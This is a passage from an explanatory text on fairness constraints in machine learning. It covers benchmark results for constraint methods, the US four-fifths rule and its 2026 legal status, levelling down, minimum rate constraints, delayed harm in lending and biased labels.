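| Card fraud | precision | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| Eye images | precision | 0.450 | 0.493 | 0.901 | 0.794 |
| Drug side effects (text) | precision | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.900 | 0.876 |
| X-rays | precision | 0.074 | 0.451 | 0.905 | 0.944 |
| Card fraud | recall | 0.936 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.668 |
| Eye images | recall | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.920 | 0.906 |
| Drug side effects (text) | recall | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.903 | 0.886 |
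| X-rays | recall | 0.693 | 0.690 | 0.900 | 0.753 |

The library missed every precision floor by a wide margin, even on the training data. It met three of the four recall floors on both training and test data, but produced many false alarms. On card fraud, its test precision under the recall floor was about 1%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the failures come from the Lagrangian approach, which does not guarantee a feasible solution to a non-convex problem. They were comparing the library with their own method, so the library's developers might have obtained better results with more tuning.

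The exact method met all eight floors in training but only two on test data. It also adds a constraint for every training example, so the current version can't handle very large datasets. Like Cotter and colleagues, Peng and colleagues suggest training for a stricter limit than the real requirement. They also mention setting the final threshold on separate validation data.

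## The four-fifths rule and the choice between equal and minimum rates

Constraint libraries let developers set any limit, and many choose 0.8, as Goh and colleagues did in their parity experiment on census data. The number comes from US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies published the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in August 1978. The Guidelines told employers how the government would judge the tests and other methods they used for hiring, promotion and similar decisions. A lender who adopts the 0.8 ratio is therefore borrowing it from another field.

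### What the rule requires

Under section 4D of the Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an agency compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with the highest rate among the groups. It generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. If the loans in the running example were jobs, the ratio would be 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

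The reference group is the group with the highest rate, and training can change which group that is. A developer with five groups therefore needs the constraint 0.8·p+(Dj) + p-(Dk) ≤ 1 for every ordered pair of groups, twenty in all.

A selection rate below the four-fifths threshold does not prove illegal discrimination. In a disparate-impact case, which concerns a neutral practice with unequal effects, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

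An employer can meet the four-fifths rule and still be found to have caused adverse impact. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the employer selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.9, but the gap is about seven times its standard error. Under the Guidelines, agencies may treat a difference this small as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

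When there are few applicants, a single hiring decision can put the ratio below four-fifths. In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the agencies give the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies do not assume adverse impact from numbers like these without other evidence, and they may look at a longer period or at results from the same test used elsewhere.

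A selection process with a good final ratio of selection rates can still be challenged over a bad ratio at an earlier step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones. The Supreme Court held that the final figures were no defence against a claim about the test. A classifier that screens applications before interviews is an intermediate step like that test.

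The EEOC applied the same analysis to hiring software in May 2023, in *Title VII and AI*, and warned employers that the four-fifths rule was only a rule of thumb. It removed the document from its website in January 2025.

### Its standing in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using it in their own enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations for programmes that receive federal money.

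On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.) The office argues that an employer who can be liable for a disparity alone will make race-based decisions to avoid one. In its view, unequal results may serve only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and aptitude tests are presumptively job-related. It does not discuss the four-fifths figure. Its detailed criticisms concern the Guidelines' rules for proving that a test predicts job performance, which include 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study.

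Other agencies followed. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal government, removed the Guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). On 8 December the EEOC voted 2-1 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). The same day, it ended a 60-year-old requirement that employers with at least 100 workers report the race and sex of their staff each year. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said erasing data would make discrimination harder to prove without ending it.

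The vote removed a federal measure of disparate impact, but employers can still be liable for it. Congress wrote that liability into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. The Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), so workers can still sue. The EEOC had stated that its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, and its agenda projected that the change would take effect in January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The duty to keep records of applicants' race, ethnicity and sex had been extended in June to mid-2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026), so many employers will still hold the data needed to compute the ratio.

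Courts have not settled whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the question in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Court narrowed a similar results-based test in voting law to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion applies that reasoning to employment but does not cover age discrimination. In May 2025 a federal court in California let plaintiffs proceed, on behalf of applicants nationwide, with a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantages older applicants.

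### Whether a rate constraint is itself discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and the law restricts it far more strictly than disparate impact. A developer who tries to fix a disparity can therefore commit disparate treatment, which is the more serious violation.

Group thresholds are the method most exposed to legal challenge. The 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The post-processing methods of Hardt, Price and Srebro set different cutoffs for different groups. A model score that ranks job applicants looks very much like a "test" in the statute's sense, though an employer could argue that it is not one.

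Training under a constraint is harder to classify legally, because the finished model need not use group membership, in which case two applicants with identical features get the same decision. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably still object. It argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination against those who are "balanced down" if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and a parity constraint makes that purpose explicit in the code. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, takes a similarly strict view in NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), saying that a decision is unlawful if race or sex motivates it even in part.

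*Ricci* is the main precedent for both sides. The city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam after White firefighters had done better on it, and the Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer everybody a fair opportunity. Defenders of constrained training compare it to designing a test, since no applicant has yet taken the test or relied on its results. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that many ways of taking race into account while building a model are not disparate treatment. The two sides disagree about whether the wrong is classifying individuals or aiming at a group result.

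The legal position is especially awkward when a constrained model loses no accuracy. On Bank Marketing, one of Cotter and colleagues' constrained models met every parity limit with a slightly lower test error than the unconstrained model. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can suggest that the employer's reason is a pretext. But it also says that an employer who adopts the alternative in order to change the racial balance discriminates.

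Keeping group membership out of the finished model can also lead it to rely on irrelevant traits that are correlated with group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, trained such a model on simulated hiring data that included hair length, which had no bearing on the job. Because hair length was correlated with sex, the model used it to bring men's and women's hiring rates closer. This helped some long-haired men and hurt some short-haired women. Separate thresholds for men and women would have been more accurate and would have reached the women the constraint was meant to help, but they use sex explicitly.

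### Ratios, differences and the direction of the incentive

A ratio and a difference allow very different gaps when selection is rare or common:

| Rate of the group selected most often | Lowest rate allowed by a ratio of 0.8 | Lowest rate allowed by a slack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.032 | 0 |

An employer that hires 4% of men could hire no women at all and still satisfy the additive constraint. A ratio therefore suits hiring better, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected. At high selection rates, however, the ratio is the laxer constraint. Selecting 90% of one group and 72% of another satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though the second group is rejected almost three times as often.

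A developer can also improve the ratio by raising both rates by the same amount. In the loan example, approving another 50% of each group would raise the rates to 1.00 and 0.80. The ratio would then be exactly 0.8, but the gap would still be 20 points.

A classifier can meet a ratio limit by raising the rate for every group. This does little harm when the decision is a benefit, apart from the cost of bad loans. It is worse when the rate measures a mistake, which is why Cotter and colleagues prefer additive slack. For example, a group with a false positive rate of 0.15 breaks the earlier limit of 125% of the overall rate when the overall rate is 0.10. If the classifier wrongly flags ten more of every hundred people who should not be flagged, both in that group and overall, the rates rise to 0.25 and 0.20. They now just meet the limit, although both are worse than before.

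### Levelling down

A lender can satisfy the four-fifths rule without approving any more applicants from group B. As with the limit on the approval gap, it can cut group A's approvals instead, here from 300 to 225, which denies loans to 75 people who would otherwise have been approved.

A solver that maximizes accuracy will not usually go that far, but it will lower group A's approval rate. As the earlier derivation showed, a multiplier on the approval gap raises group A's threshold and lowers group B's. A floor of 0.40 on group B's approval rate, written p-(B) ≤ 0.60, does not involve group A, so it lowers group B's threshold and leaves group A's at 0.50.

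Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a common result of how researchers define fairness. Most methods shrink a gap while preserving as much accuracy as possible, which does not require anyone's outcome to improve. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms the better-off group for no benefit where good performance is valuable in itself, as in medical diagnosis. They also think it shows too little concern for the people affected, stigmatises the group it was meant to help, and wastes the chance to reduce real inequality.

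Two earlier results fit this description: the Bank Marketing network that achieved parity by predicting negative for everyone, and the lender that met equalized odds by making group A's decisions worse. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in image classifiers in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, which Russell co-wrote. The existing fairness methods they tested narrowed the gaps by lowering performance for all groups, especially those that had been doing best. They studied large networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. Constrained linear models on tabular data may not behave the same way, and in such models the lowest-rate group often does gain.

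As an alternative, they propose minimum rate constraints. For a cancer screening model, a hospital would set the lowest recall it could accept and require every group to reach it, rather than requiring equal recall. The hospital would then have no reason to lower recall for a group already above the minimum. If the model can't reach the minimum, the hospital has to collect better data, buy better scanners or send more patients for a second look. The same three researchers helped build the OxonFair toolkit, which lets users set these minimums directly.

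### Replies in favour of equality

The levelling-down objection is older than machine learning. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Equality or Priority?* that someone who values equality for its own sake must think it would be in one way better if the sighted lost their eyes and became as badly off as the blind. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, accepts this implication and denies that it is absurd. Equality can be one value among several, so a change can be better in that respect and much worse overall. On this view, levelling down shows only that a developer shouldn't pursue equality alone, a weaker conclusion than Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell want to draw.

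A more practical reply to the critique is that some goods are in fixed supply. If an employer has 50 interview places, each extra place for group B comes from group A, so a floor for group B lowers group A's rate, as a parity constraint does. The critique is strongest for medical diagnosis, where missing a tumour in one patient does not help another, and weakest for jobs, where the four-fifths rule applies.

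Floors also allow large gaps between groups. A model with a recall of 0.99 for one group and 0.75 for another meets a recall floor of 0.75, and its developer then has no further reason to examine the difference. A company that sets its own floor may also set it at whatever its model already achieves. Comparing each group with the best-served group sets a standard that the company did not pick. It also keeps an incentive to improve predictions, which Hardt, Price and Srebro value in equalized odds.

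A developer can combine a minimum rate with a comparison between groups. If the lender adds the "no lost benefits" constraint for group A, p-(A) ≤ 0.50, to the four-fifths constraint, it must approve at least 300 people in group A and at least 160 in group B. It then can't meet the ratio by levelling down.

### When more approvals do harm

Preventing levelling down doesn't guarantee that the extra approvals help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what a loan does to the borrower's credit score. A borrower who repays gains points and one who defaults loses more. In their simulations the gain was 75 points and the loss 150. Someone with a chance η of repaying can therefore expect a change of

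75·η - 150·(1 - η)

which is positive only if η is above 2/3.

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a repayment probability of η = 0.8, so it lends only to people who can expect their scores to rise. More generally, the paper shows that lending for profit never lowers a group's average score if the lender's break-even probability is higher than the borrower's. But this lender excludes people with repayment probabilities between 0.67 and 0.8, who would also have gained, so a constraint that brings them in makes the group better off.

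A stronger constraint can leave the group worse off. Suppose a profit-seeking lender approves 50 people in a group, each with a 0.9 chance of repaying. Each gains 52.5 credit-score points on average, or 2,625 in total. Parity with a richer group requires more approvals, but the remaining applicants each have a 0.5 chance of repaying and would lose 37.5 points on average. With 60 more approvals, the total is 2,625 - 2,250 = 375. The group still gains, but less than it would have without the constraint, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. With 80 more approvals, the total is 2,625 - 3,000 = -375. The group ends up with lower scores than if nobody had lent to it, which they call active harm.

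Equal opportunity can cause active harm as well, and Liu and colleagues proved that neither criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group. In their tests on credit score data from 2003, the results depended on the lender's ratio of losses to profits. They also found that a constraint is more likely to help if the scores underestimate a group's real chance of repaying, because an unconstrained lender then approves too few of its members. Scores may do this for people with little credit history.

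The deliberately simple model follows borrowers for one step and counts only the credit score, though a loan that ends in default may still have paid for a year of college. Even with these simplifications, it shows that the benefit of an approval depends on who receives it. A minimum approval rate can keep a classifier from leaving a group behind, but like parity, it can also push a lender to approve people whose scores are below the borrower's break-even point, where the loan is likely to harm them.

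### Labels that carry the bias

Recall floors and equal opportunity avoid part of this problem by counting only people who would repay, but they depend on records that identify those people correctly. Suppose 100 people in group B would repay, but a loan company wrongly recorded missed payments for 20 of them. The classifier, trained on these records, approves 64 of the 80 recorded repayers and 4 of the other 20. Its recall on the records is 0.80, the same as group A's, so equal opportunity appears to hold exactly. Its true recall in group B is 68/100, which is 12 points lower, and an audit of these records cannot detect the gap.

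Missing labels also distort recall, because lenders learn the outcome only for applicants they approved. If past loan officers approved people in group B only when their credit histories were spotless, the labelled repayers in that group are the ones easiest to identify, and recall measured on them overstates recall on the group's other repayers.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program widely used by US health systems to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were sicker at any given score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients flagged for extra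 help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A constraint requiring equal recall among high-cost patients would not have addressed the problem, because it defines need by cost rather than illness.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that a criterion such as equalized odds preserves whatever bias the labels contain, because any classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly satisfies it. Hardt, Price and Srebro consider the same property an advantage, which it is when the labels are sound. Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, which is the best reason to use it when they are suspect. However, it constrains only the approval rate in each group, and the classifier still learns from the suspect labels whom to approve.

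### What each limit would mean for the lender

The table applies five limits to the loan example, in which group A has a recall of 0.80 and group B has a recall of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.75.

| Limit | How group B could gain | How the lender could meet it without helping group B | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio of at least 0.8 | 40 more loans | make 75 fewer loans in group A | no |
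| Recall gap of at most 0.05 | 15 more loans to repayers | reject 45 more repayers in group A | yes |
| Approval rate of at least 0.40 in group B | 40 more loans | lend to people who will default | no |
| Recall of at least 0.75 in group B | 15 more loans to repayers | none, but it may also make many bad loans | yes |
| Accuracy of at least 0.75 in group B | no gain required | reject everyone in group B | yes |

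Minimum accuracy is the weakest of the floors here because only a quarter of group B would repay, so a lender who rejects all 400 applicants is right about 300 of them. Even a floor of 0.80 would allow the lender to cut approvals from 120 to 55, since approving 40 repayers and 15 non-repayers would raise its accuracy to 0.81. Accuracy floors make more sense where both kinds of mistake hurt the person concerned about equally, as with the regional limits on Google's map classifier.

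If the labels are right, a recall floor is the only limit in the table that guarantees loans to people in group B who would repay them. It doesn't limit bad loans, so a lender worried about delayed harm would also cap group B's false positive rate. A cap at the current rate of 0.20 would allow no more than the 60 bad loans the lender already makes. Reaching a recall of 0.75 under that cap would require a model that distinguishes group B's repayers from its non-repayers better than the current one. Changing the threshold or multiplier can't achieve this if the data doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.
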